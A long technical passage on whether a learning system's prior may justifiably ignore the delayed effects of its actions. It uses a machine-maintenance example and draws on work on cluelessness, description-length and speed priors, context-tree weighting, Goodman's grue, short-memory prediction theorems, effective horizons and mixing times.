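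Greaves worries about cases where people have real but conflicting reasons. Charities that distribute bednets against malaria save children's lives, which also affects the later size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Because these arguments are not symmetric, the principle of indifference does not apply. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, as distinct from the simple kind, in which any story about the effects of two actions is equally plausible with the actions swapped. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

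The machine can illustrate both kinds. Add a world L′, where each *service* causes 300 units of damage 400 days later, perhaps because opening the housing lets in dirt. If the engineers have equal credence in L and L′, the late effects cancel and the system should skip. In general it should service the machine only if

300 × (credence in L − credence in L′) > 1

With a credence of 1 in 100 in L, servicing is worthwhile as long as the credence in L′ is below 1 in 150. Suppose the engineers can narrow the credence in L′ only to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. Servicing has the higher expected value at the low end of that range, and skipping does at the high end. Greaves considers representing this state of mind with a set of probability functions. Under her liberal rule, which forbids an action only if some alternative is better on every function in the set, both choices are permissible. Under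 her restrictive rule, which forbids an action if some alternative is better on even one function, neither choice is permissible. She leaves open the possibility that a rational agent should settle on one credence, in which case the ordinary calculation applies.

In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) gives a less pessimistic reply to Lenman, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if people remain ignorant of most consequences of each act. Her argument suits a learning system well because training selects a policy that the system will apply many times, so a tendency that is undetectable in one decision can dominate the total effect over thousands.

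### Tarsney's model of lasting differences

When there is some reason to expect a distant effect in one direction, its importance depends on how long the effect lasts. Tarsney models this with a choice between two ways to spend $1 million. The first is public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, and he treats this as one unit of value. The second is reducing the risk of human extinction, for which he counts only the benefits more than 1,000 years from now. He assumes the money raises the probability that humanity survives until then by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately low figure.

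Later events can wipe out the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved, or a new intelligent species might have replaced a civilisation that died out. Tarsney calls these *exogenous nullifying events* and assumes that they occur at a constant rate of r a year, whichever option the donor chooses. The probability that none has occurred by time t is e^(−rt). If humanity stays on Earth and produces v = 600,000 units of value a year, the expected value of the money is

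EV = p v ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

where T is 500 million years. Since p × v is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, reducing extinction risk beats public health only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one nullifying event in 83 million years.

In the other version of the model, people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of settled stars then grows roughly as the cube of time, and the threshold for r rises to about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. The expected value is very sensitive to r, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. Cutting r from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raises the expected value from about 3 units to about 33,000. Raising p to 10⁻¹⁰ and making v a hundred times larger changes the Earth-bound threshold to 0.006 a year.

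Tarsney thinks r could plausibly be almost anything below 0.01 a year. This uncertainty favours the far future because, at large t, the average of e^(−rt) over several possible rates comes almost entirely from the lowest ones. A credence of 1 in 1,000 in space settlement, and a further 1 in 1,000 in r ≤ 10⁻⁶, is enough for an expected value of at least 47 units. Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritising the far future holds for people who maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, which he finds uncomfortable. He acknowledges that his inputs are partly guesses, so the numbers are less reliable than the form of the model.

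That form also applies to the machine if the nullifying event is a complete overhaul that comes at random and erases all traces of earlier skips. With a credence of 1 in 100 in world L, the expected damage from a skip is 3e^(−400r), where r is now the daily rate of overhauls. This exceeds the cost of a service if overhauls come less often than about once every 364 days.

Suppose the engineers don't know the rate, and think overhauls come every 50 days or every 2,000 days with equal probability. If they put the average of the two rates into the formula, they get an expected damage of 0.05, and the system skips servicing the machine. They should instead calculate the damage for each rate and average the results, which gives 1.23, so the system should service the machine.

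### Effects a learner may ignore

The averaging argument works for late effects that the designers have no reason to expect from one action more than from another. Suppose the system logs a reading one second later than it might have. The delay could change next year's weather over the factory, but nobody has reason to think it makes storms more likely rather than less. A learner can leave such effects out of its calculations, and they probably make up most of what its actions change.

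World L is different because every skip causes damage and none prevents any. If 10,000 skips had late effects of 300 units with random signs, the total would average zero and typically be about 24,000 units in either direction. In world L the same skips cause 3 million units of damage. The engineers may doubt that they are in world L, but their credence already accounts for that doubt. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think it more likely after one action than another, even if it is very unlikely either way. By that standard the damage in world L is foreseeable at a credence of 1 in 1,000, although the expected damage is then too small to justify a service.

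A learner that has seen only 30-day results has no data favouring L over L′, so its ignorance may look symmetric. But suppose the engineers' knowledge of bearings and dirt supports credences of 1 in 100 for L and 1 in 1,000 for L′. If they give the learner equal credences anyway, it will skip every service, with an expected loss of 1.7 units each time.

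## The argument from simplicity

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Worlds S and L fit everything the system sees in its 30 days equally well, and S looks simpler, because L is S with an extra rule about day 400. A defender of the short-range prior can argue that late effects are improbable because they take longer to describe. The strength of this argument depends on how much longer the description is and which language it is written in.

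### Probability from length

A description-length prior makes the preference for simpler hypotheses exact. Suppose every hypothesis is written in binary digits in some fixed language. The number of bits in its shortest statement is its *description length*, and a hypothesis of n bits gets a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no complete statement in the language is the beginning of another, 2⁻ⁿ is the probability of producing a given n-bit statement by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so the weights cannot add up to more than 1.

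The most general version uses a programming language that can express any computation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Feed coin flips to a universal machine, meaning one that can imitate any other, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with a string x:

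M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. For a learner that acts, the programs take its actions as input and return observations and rewards. No algorithm can compute this prior exactly, so it serves mainly as an ideal for judging the priors that a machine can use.

### What it costs to name a delay

Compare a world where a skipped service does its damage after 30 days with one where the damage comes after 400. The descriptions differ only in a number. Writing a number d in binary takes about log₂ d bits, but a reader also has to know where the number ends. One solution is to state first how many digits it has, in a form that marks its own end. The total is about log₂ d + 2 log₂ log₂ d bits, which gives a weight of

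2^−(log₂ d + 2 log₂ log₂ d) = 1 / (d (log₂ d)²)

This falls a little faster than 1/d but far more slowly than any exponential.

The *Elias delta code*, a standard tool in data compression, works this way. In binary, 400 is 110010000, which has nine digits, and nine is 1001, which has four digits. The code for 400 starts with three zeros, to show that a four-digit number follows, and then gives 1001. It ends with the binary digits of 400, leaving out the leading 1 because every positive binary number starts with 1. The result is 000 1001 10010000, or 15 bits.

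| Delay in days | Length in the delta code | Weight relative to a 30-day delay | The same, if weight halved every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 15 bits | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 5,200 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 38 bits | about 1 in 540 million | 1 in 2^33,333,332 |

A delay of exactly 400 days has a weight of only 1 in 32,768, but every other specific delay of about that length is improbable too. The engineers care about the total probability that the damage comes after their window. Adding up the delta code's weights gives a probability of 19% that the delay is longer than 30 days, 11% that it is at least 400 days, and 6% that it is at least 32,768 days, or about 90 years. The total weight beyond day d falls very slowly, roughly as 1/log d.

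Suppose the learner assigns probability c to the hypothesis that a skip causes 300 units of damage after some delay. The expected damage beyond the window is then 300 × 0.19 × c, or 57c, which exceeds the cost of a service if c is above 1 in 57. A prior that included no knowledge of machines would give equal weight to the hypothesis that servicing causes late damage, since it takes just as many bits to describe, and the two would cancel as in the averaging argument. But the short-range prior implies that late effects of either kind are improbable, which the delta code doesn't support.

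The size of the damage raises a similar problem. If the learner also encodes the damage m as a number, the weight on m falls as 1/(m (log₂ m)²). The expected damage sums m times this weight, or 1/(log₂ m)², over all m, and that sum is infinite. Anyone who uses such a prior must therefore limit how much damage one day can do.

### Delays that need no number

A universal language can describe some large numbers in fewer bits than the delta code can, for example by expressing a billion as 10 to the power 9. The numbers 10 and 9 take 8 bits each in the delta code, so the total is 16 bits plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to raise one number to the power of another. If that instruction takes fewer than 11 bits, a delay of a billion days gets more weight than a typical delay of about 300,000 days, which takes 27 bits.

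Most numbers have no program much shorter than their own binary digits. About 537 million numbers have 30 binary digits, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them can have a program shorter than 19 bits, because there are too few such programs. The exceptions still matter because they occur at every scale. The shortest program for 10 to the power of a billion, for example, is only a little longer than the shortest one for a billion. For any computable curve that falls to zero, however slowly, infinitely many delays have weights in the universal prior that lie above it.

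Many real delays also come from something that builds up to a threshold. Suppose a skipped service leaves a scratch in a bearing, the scratch doubles in depth every 40 days, and the bearing breaks when the scratch goes through the metal, which takes ten doublings. The delay is 400 days, but the only numbers needed to describe it are the scratch's initial depth, its growth rate and the thickness of the metal. A learner may need all of these anyway to predict the vibration it measures in the first month. If so, to predict the breakdown it only has to add the rule that a bearing breaks when a scratch goes through it.

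Effects that never end can be even simpler to describe. To describe a latch that never resets, you only have to say that the bit stays as it is, while for a bit that resets after 30 days you also have to specify the reset and the number 30. By this measure a permanent effect is simpler than a brief one, but the defender needs brief effects to be simpler.

### A language that makes delays expensive

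Other description-length priors penalise delays much more heavily. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced a data-compression method, *context-tree weighting*, that predicts the next symbol of a binary sequence from the symbols before it. Each hypothesis is a tree that branches on the most recent symbol, then on the one before that, and so on, down to a maximum depth D. Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds a probability that the next symbol is 1. A tree's prediction can depend on many past symbols after some histories and on only the most recent one after others.

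To write down the shape of a tree, one starts at the root and writes 1 for every branching and 0 for every leaf. Leaves at depth D need no mark, since no branching is possible there. Suppose D is 3 and the tree has three leaves, for histories that end in 00, in 10 and in 1. Its code is 11000, or 5 bits. In general a tree with |S| leaves costs

Γ = |S| − 1 + (number of leaves above depth D)

and gets a prior weight of 2^(−Γ). The method averages the predictions of all trees with these weights.

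Suppose the next symbol depends only on the symbol ten steps back. The tree must branch on the nine symbols in between before it can branch on that one, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 branch points. Describing its structure takes 1,023 + 1,024 = 2,047 bits, or 1,023 bits if the maximum depth is exactly ten.

Later papers reach the same figures in other ways. For a version without a maximum depth, Kim and Talata's *Estimation of the Likelihood for Context Set Models* gives the number of bits needed to encode the tree's structure as 2|S| − 1, which is again 2,047 for 1,024 leaves. *bacontrees* (2026), a paper about a statistical software package, reproduces context-tree weighting with a weight of 1/4 for each leaf above the maximum depth and 1/2 for each leaf at the maximum depth. If we multiply the weights of the 1,024 leaves and rescale so that the probabilities of all the trees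 sum to 1, the tree's probability is 2^(−2047) when every leaf is above the maximum depth and 2^(−1023) when every leaf is at it.

Dependence on a symbol d steps back takes 2^(d+1) − 1 bits to describe if the tree may go deeper than d. At 30 steps this is more than 2 billion bits, and at 400 steps the number of bits has 121 digits. A learner with this prior would treat dependence on a single distant symbol as practically impossible.

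Such a tree also takes a lot of data to learn. Willems and his co-authors prove that, on any sequence of T symbols, their method uses at most

Γ + |S| (½ log₂(T/|S|) + 1) + 2

more bits than someone who knew the tree and its probabilities in advance, provided that T is at least |S|. The middle term is the cost of estimating a separate probability at each leaf. For the ten-step example and 100,000 symbols it comes to about 4,400 bits, although the 1,024 leaves hold only two different probabilities. Estimating just those two would cost about 18 bits.

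*Context Tree Switching* (2011) describes the weighting as an "Ockham-like penalty" on large trees. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the length of a tree's code to approximate the tree's Kolmogorov complexity. The approximation is poor for the ten-step example, because a universal language can describe that tree with a fixed instruction (branch fully to a given depth and use only the deepest symbol) plus 8 bits for the number 10. For 400 steps, it needs the same instruction plus 15 bits for the number.

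### The same dependence for ten bits

A small change to the tree language removes nearly all of the penalty. *Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) lets the tree skip over runs of symbols. In one example, the data are an alphabetical list of six-letter words joined into a single sequence. The best clue to the next letter is often the letter in the same position in the previous word, six places back. An ordinary tree has to branch on the five letters in between, which scatters the data over many branches. A tree with one skip can branch on the sixth letter back directly.

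In this scheme, each possible skip from the root has a starting weight of 1/(4D), and each of the two resulting leaves has a weight of 1/2. Dependence on one symbol ten steps back therefore has a weight of 1/(16D). With a maximum depth D of 48, this weight is 1/768, a penalty of about 10 bits instead of 2,047.

Describing dependence on a single earlier symbol also takes the same number of bits for every distance from 2 steps to 47, since all skips from the root start with equal weight. At 48 steps, the maximum depth, it takes only about 8 bits, because leaves there have a weight of 1 instead of 1/2. If the maximum depth were 500, dependence on a symbol 400 steps back would take 13 bits, which is less than the delta code takes to write 400. A cut-off has replaced the penalty on delay, and someone has to choose where to put it. Allowing the tree to skip once also makes the work for each new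 symbol grow as the cube of the maximum depth, rather than in proportion to the depth as in ordinary context-tree weighting.

Kim and Talata show how much the number of cases needed to describe the same process can depend on the language, even in a small example. The next symbol in their process depends on up to four previous symbols, so there are 16 possible histories. An ordinary context tree describes the process with 9 cases. A tree that can ignore a position needs 7, and their own models, which can ignore a position after some symbols but not others, need 5. They add that dependence on a particular past position, whatever symbols come in between, is natural in some fields, such as bioinformatics.

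### Penalties on memory and running time

A prior can penalise the memory a machine would need to run the environment, instead of the length of the environment's description. BoMAI, a proposed design for a boxed AI agent, uses such a prior. How this prior treats delayed effects depends on how much information about the past the environment must store.

Suppose the system skips only one service, and the damage comes 400 days later. The environment needs a counter that can reach 400, which takes 9 bits. In general, a counter for one event with a delay of d days needs about log₂ d bits. In world L, however, every skip causes its own damage 400 days later, so the environment needs 400 bits to record what the system did on each of the last 400 days, like the tray with 400 slots. Willems and his co-authors give the matching result for trees, that a machine running a tree model needs at least as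 many states as the tree has leaves. A full record of d binary symbols therefore takes at least d bits.

If each bit of memory halves the weight, the single delayed event has a weight of 1 in 512, while world L has a weight of 2^(−400) and is practically ruled out. But the same prior hardly penalises lasting effects. A latch needs one bit of memory however long it stays set. A damaged part with a 1 in 400 chance of breaking each day also needs one bit, though it lasts 400 days on average. A running total of all skipped services needs about 20 bits to count to a million. The prior therefore penalises environments that replay a detailed record after a long time, but wear in real machines usually works more like a running total.

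*Speed priors* penalise running time. The version that Filan and his co-authors propose divides the weight of each program by the time t it takes:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

*The New AI* explains that the original speed prior is based on the fastest way of describing something, whereas Solomonoff's prior favours the shortest. Under the speed prior, a program that takes 1,000 times as long loses about as much weight as one that is 10 bits longer. The total weight of everything that no program can produce within time t is at most proportional to 1/t.

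A speed prior penalises a long delay only for the extra work it causes, because a program that prints 400 days of observations needs at least 400 steps in world S too. Updating a counter takes only a few steps a day. Even if the program for world L crossed a tape of 400 cells and came back every day, it would take about 800 steps a day. Compared with a program that takes one step a day, the penalty is just under 10 bits. A speed prior therefore barely penalises a timer, though it would give a low weight to an environment that runs a huge calculation to decide whether the machine breaks tomorrow.

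Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior does penalise long delays, for an odd reason. Filan and his co-authors show that it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to

Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

The length of the program counts twice, so specifying a delay of 400 days takes 30 bits instead of 15. Doubling the lengths in the delta code and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 lowers the probability of a delay of at least 400 days from 11% to about 1 in 770,000. The doubling comes from the schedule Schmidhuber's algorithm uses to divide running time among programs. It is unrelated to how long effects last in the world, so it is no reason to believe the lower figure.

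### Grue, and skips that are harmless until day 400

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first seen after t.

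Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But let *bleen* mean blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green object as one that is grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" mentions a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* concludes that we need to separate *projectible* predicates, which we may extend from past cases to new ones, from the rest.

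The same construction works for the machine. Call a skip *harmlate* if it does no damage for 399 days and 300 units on day 400. Every skip the system has seen in its 30-day window is consistent with being harmless and with being harmlate. In ordinary English, world S has the shorter description. In a language where "harmlate" is a basic word, world L has the shorter description, "every skip is harmlate", and world S has to be described as one where skips are harmlate except that nothing happens on day 400.

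Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. "Green" is the better word because people have used it successfully in many past predictions, while nobody has used "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this is no better than the solutions he rejected. For delays, entrenchment also depends on whose record is used. If the engineers count predictions that came true within 30 days, "harmless" and "harmlate" would have done equally well. They could instead count what mechanics know about worn bearings, but then they are relying much more on evidence about machines than on simplicity.

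A forum post, *The New Riddle of Induction*, replies that there is a neutral perspective. An agent cannot be certain that its own perspective is neutral, but it can be much more confident in some perspectives than in others. This reply has some merit, because a device needs a clock to detect grue but not to detect green. Similarly, a detector for harmlate skips must keep track of when each skip happened. These differences do not depend on which words people learned first. But this approach measures simplicity by the memory a device needs, and by that standard a latch is very simple.

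### How far the choice of language can change the answer

A theorem limits how much two universal languages can disagree. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each. The *invariance theorem* states that there is a constant c, which doesn't depend on x, such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every x

The reason is that a universal machine can run a program written in another language if the program comes with an interpreter, as Filan and his co-authors describe. Adding the interpreter lengthens the program by the interpreter's length, so c need be no larger than the length of the longer of the two interpreters. The weights of a hypothesis in the two languages therefore differ by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ.

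The theorem puts no limit on c. The maintenance system should service the machine if its credence in world L is 1 in 100 and skip the service if it is 1 in 1,000, a difference of less than 4 bits. An interpreter is usually much longer than that. There is also no accepted test for which universal language is the natural one.

More data usually make the constant less important. A hypothesis that starts 20 bits behind, or at odds of about a million to one, catches up after 20 observations that are each twice as probable under it as under its rival. But everything in the 30-day window is equally probable in both worlds, so the advantage that a language gives to world S never shrinks. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that unlucky or adversarial priors, such as his "dogmatic prior", can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically. He concludes that prior-dependent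 measures of optimality are "entirely subjective".

The theorem does establish that every universal language can encode a delay d in at most log₂ d + 2 log₂ log₂ d + c bits, for some constant c, so none of them can make the weight of a delay fall exponentially with its length. This limit does not apply to context trees because their language is not universal. It cannot express "look ten steps back", so the difference in description length keeps growing with the distance. A defender who wants the weight of delays to fall exponentially has to use such a restricted language.

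### Does an expensive language assume the conclusion?

In one sense, the description language clearly favors short-range effects. Willems and his co-authors made the tree branch on recent symbols first, so an isolated distant dependence needs a very long description. Bellemare and his co-authors changed the rules, and the extra length almost disappeared without any new evidence about the world. In *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020), the user also sets the maximum depth and a parameter that controls the weights. Justifying a short-range prior by the length of these descriptions therefore repeats an assumption built into the language.

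The best reply is that a real learner has to use some language of this kind, because nobody can run the universal prior. A learner that kept a separate estimate for every possible history of 30 binary symbols would need more than a billion estimates, and it would have no data for most of them. A real learner has to leave out part of the history, and recent events are often the most useful to keep. On this view, the designers chose the language because it fits in memory, and the short-range prior is an unintended consequence.

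This is a good reason to build such a learner, but it justifies the prior only as useful, and a false prior can be useful. The learner's memory is not evidence of how long wear lasts in a bearing. If engineers believe that world L has a probability of 1 in 100, running their system on a small computer gives them no reason to change that figure.

Limited memory doesn't always force a short range, either. *Dynamic-Depth Context Tree Weighting* presents a method that limits the tree's size but not its depth, so it can follow a few histories a long way back. On tasks that required memory of past observations, it learned without advance knowledge of how much history mattered. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) includes a way to choose the maximum range from the data. *Universal reinforcement learning* proves that its algorithm's average cost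 converges to the optimum if what happens next depends only on some finite window of recent actions and observations. None of these methods could find the damage in world L from separate 30-day pieces of experience, but they might find it in a longer record.

The engineers can also change what the learner observes. Suppose the machine has missed one service, and a display shows in nine binary digits how many days ago that was. If those digits are the latest symbols the learner reads each day, a context tree only has to check whether they equal 400. It can do this along a single path with 10 leaves, which takes 19 bits to describe. Without the display, a tree that reads one symbol a day would have to go back 400 steps, and the number of bits needed to describe it would have 121 digits. The machine and the delay are the same in both cases, but the engineers would need some reason to think a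 missed service still mattered before they installed the display.

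## The argument from observed regularity

Which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language used to describe it, so a defender of the short-range prior may prefer to appeal to experience. In most environments that researchers have measured, knowing recent events is enough to predict or act well. On this argument, a learner should expect the same of its next environment.

Suppose the engineers follow n machines of the same make, each for more than 400 days after a skipped service, and none suffers late damage. If they initially considered every possible share of type-L machines equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next machine is type L. With 299 machines, this is just below the break-even point of 1 in 300, so the system may skip the service. But if the engineers had watched each machine for only 30 days, even a million machines would not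 have changed their credence that the next one is type L. The argument therefore needs records that are long enough as well as numerous.

In some records, dependence on the past appears to be short-range. De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of temporal dependence in discrete stochastic processes*, studied daily records of whether it rained at places across the contiguous United States. They calculated how much each extra day of history improves a forecast of the next day. Models that use only the last few days described the rainfall well, although the strength of the dependence on earlier days varied with region and season.

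### Games where random play is informative

Games are more relevant than rain because a learner's actions affect what happens in them. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments from common tests of reinforcement learning. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 small grid puzzles. All are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. For each environment, a program listed every state and what every action did there, which let the researchers calculate the best policy exactly.

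They then considered a player who chooses every action at random. The random policy's *Q-value* for an action is the average total reward from taking that action now and playing randomly until the end. Always choosing the action with the highest Q-value was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO, a widely used learning method, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 environments, and this rule was optimal in 80 of them. It was optimal in only 24 of the 60 environments where PPO failed.

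This is encouraging for the defender. In two-thirds of the environments, a learner could find the best action without working out how it would play afterwards. Where that failed, looking a few steps ahead was often enough. The paper's planning algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average reward. In a game with A possible actions and T steps, this uses T²Aᵏm steps of play. The *effective horizon* combines k and m in one number:

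H = the smallest value, over all k, of k + log_A(m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of continuations that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The algorithm then needs T²Aᴴ steps in total. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2, so the algorithm needs fewer than 200 million steps. The worst case for a game of that size is about 10²⁵ steps. PPO and DQN, another standard method, each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

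The effective horizon, though, measures how much planning a learner needs, not how long its actions have effects. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a game where every correct move earns a point. If the game awards all the points at the end instead, the effective horizon stays small, because the random continuations also run to the end and so include those points.

World L has the same feature. In a run of 800 days, a skip during the first 400 lowers the total reward by 299 whatever the system does later, so servicing has the higher value even under the random policy. The random choices that follow add noise, but by a rough calculation 1,400 continuations per action are enough for an even chance of getting every decision right. The effective horizon is therefore at most 1 + log₂ 1,400, or about 11.5, although the damage appears 400 days after the skip. In a run of 200 days, the longest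 in BRIDGE, the damage would never appear and skipping would be optimal.

An older measure, the *effective planning window*, matches the short-range prior more closely. It is the number of steps of reward that a learner must count to choose well if it ignores all later reward. Its estimates of how long PPO took to learn were typically wrong by a factor of about 110,000, compared with 31 for the effective horizon. Even in these short games, then, learners often seem to benefit from distant rewards that they don't need to plan for in detail.

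In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the 155 environments by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. They also built a learner, SQIRL, that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It succeeded in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed. These results explain why simple methods work on familiar games, but they don't cover language-model agents that browse websites and change files.

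### Why a short memory can predict well

A theorem gives the defender support that does not depend on any particular collection of games. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, compared two forecasters of the next observation. One knows how the process works and remembers its entire past, while the other uses only the last ℓ observations. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to record what happens next if one relies on the second forecaster instead of the first. If I is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future, the best forecaster with a window of ℓ satisfies

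average error ≤ I / ℓ

The reason is that the past contains only I bits of information about the future, which limits how often the short-memory forecaster can predict badly because an earlier event is outside its window. When it does, the next observation must contain information about that event. This observation is now in the window and improves later forecasts.

For a process whose statistics do not change over time, the proof is short. Let X be everything before some moment and x₁, x₂, … the observations after it. The information that X gives about the first ℓ of them is a sum:

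I(X; x₁ … x_ℓ) = Σ I(X; xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), for j from 1 to ℓ

The term for j is the average error of a forecaster who remembers only j − 1 observations. The terms never increase as j grows, because remembering more cannot make the best forecast worse. They add up to at most I, so the last of the ℓ terms is at most I/ℓ. A forecaster who remembers one more observation does at least as well.

For a process with n hidden states, I is at most log₂ n, however slowly the process mixes. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats one sequence of n binary symbols forever. Its starting position in the sequence determines every later symbol, but a forecaster can predict it from a window of past symbols whose length grows only as log n.

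Suppose the latch from the locality argument never resets, so one action raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 60% on every later day. The latch has two hidden states, so I is at most 1 bit, and a forecaster with a 100-day window has an average error of at most 0.01 bits a day. The forecaster does not need a record of the action, because 30 days of data contain about 18 faults if the latch is set and about 3 if it is not, which is nearly always enough to tell the two states apart. Since recent data are enough even though the action's effect is permanent, success with a short memory is not evidence that actions have short-range effects.

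### A rare skip with a late cost

The theorem also concerns the average error, which can be small even if the forecaster misses every event that matters. Suppose a crew looks after a machine in world L and skips a service on a random 1 day in 1,000. Any damage comes from a skip 400 days earlier, which a forecaster with a 30-day window cannot see, so the best it can do is to forecast a 0.1% chance of damage every day. A forecaster with the full record knows exactly when damage will come. The average gap between them is

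0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits a day

This is well within the theorem's limit. The past determines the damage on each of the next 400 days, so I is about 4.6 bits, and I/30 is about 0.15. The short-memory forecaster is also right about how often damage happens, and on 99.9% of days it gives damage a very low probability and no damage happens.

Suppose the maintenance system now uses this forecast to choose its actions. The predicted chance of damage is 0.1% whether it services the machine or skips, and skipping saves 1 unit, so it skips every day. From day 400 onwards, damage to the machine is 300 units a day. The forecaster's average error was small only because the crew had rarely skipped, even though dependence at lag 400 was 1 throughout.

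Sharan and colleagues draw a similar lesson about language. They note that no short segment conveys the main message of a story, so for such tasks their theorem partly shows that average error is a poor measure. They suggest scoring a forecaster only at chosen moments, as in a test that asks questions about a text, or giving more weight to less common observations. For the machine, the score would have to give extra weight to the rare days with damage.

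### Text has no typical range

The guarantee is useful only if I is small, but in text I keeps growing with the length of the passage. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, split passages of length L into two equal halves and used a large language model to estimate how much information the halves share, meaning how much easier the second half is to predict given the first. In English books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia, the shared information grew as a power of the length, L^β, over thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

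Earlier estimates of β range from about 0.5, for passages of up to 100 characters, to about 0.95, for millions of tokens. Chen and colleagues think the 0.95 estimate is probably too high. A passage 100 times longer shares 10 times as much information between its halves if β is 0.5, and 79 times as much if β is 0.95. The forecaster's window would have to grow in the same proportion to keep the same guarantee from the short-memory theorem. A model also needs memory that grows at least as fast as the shared information to handle long texts properly.

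The power laws that Lin and Tegmark found describe how the information shared by two single symbols falls off with the distance between them. Chen and colleagues call it misleading to infer the structure of long-range dependence in language from such pairs. They constructed two families of random sequences in which the information between pairs falls off in exactly the same way. The information shared by the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of its length in one family, but only as a logarithm in the other. Measuring pairs can therefore miss dependence that many symbols carry together.

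*Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin and Tran, 2024) also finds long memory in language, using a different method. It reports that language has similar patterns at every scale, from words to whole documents, with no characteristic context length. It estimates the Hurst parameter of language at about 0.70 ± 0.09. The parameter is 0.5 for a process with no long-range dependence and higher for one where fluctuations persist. In the standard model of such a process, a value of 0.70 means that correlations fall as the lag to the power −0.6. At lag 400 they would still be about a fifth of their value at lag 30.

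These results show that text, a heavily studied kind of data, is not short-range, and that the short-memory theorem gives a weaker guarantee as the text gets longer. They do not measure the effects of a learner's actions.

### Mixing times in larger environments

Since an action cannot matter much after the mixing time has passed, short mixing times would be good evidence for the prior. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* that researchers should not expect mixing times to stay short as problems get larger. They define a class of environments that can grow by having larger regions or more regions with narrow passages between them. They prove that the mixing time in this class grows at least as fast as some positive power of the number of states. A learner takes longer to leave a large region, so its starting point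 affects its later position for longer.

Riemer and colleagues tested the idea on sequences of seven Atari games and of five tasks in which the learner controls a moving body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Trained policies played one game or task for a fixed number of steps before the environment switched to another at random. The researchers measured how long the average reward took to settle near its long-run value. For a fixed margin of error, this time grew in proportion to the number of tasks and to the time between switches. Extrapolating to a common setup, in which agents train on six Atari games for 50 million steps each, they estimate that the average would take about 5 billion steps to settle within 10% of its long-run value and about 15 billion to settle within 5%.

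These long mixing times may only reflect how long it takes to sample all the games, since the games switch on a fixed timetable that the learner cannot change. They do not show that a single move matters for billions of steps. A bad move in Breakout may have no effect once Breakout is over, so the effects of actions could be short-lived even though mixing is slow. But the measurements do mean that a designer cannot cite fast mixing in a small environment as evidence that effects will fade equally fast in a large one.

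Learning only from recent experience hurt an agent's performance in a simpler experiment. Riemer and colleagues trained the agent to reach goals in a grid of 1,000 cells. With a single goal, it learned the task almost perfectly within 10,000 steps. When there were many goals and each stayed in place for a long time, it did little better than an agent that moved at random, because training on the current goal interfered with what it had learned about the others.

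### Judging an agent's actions after the fact

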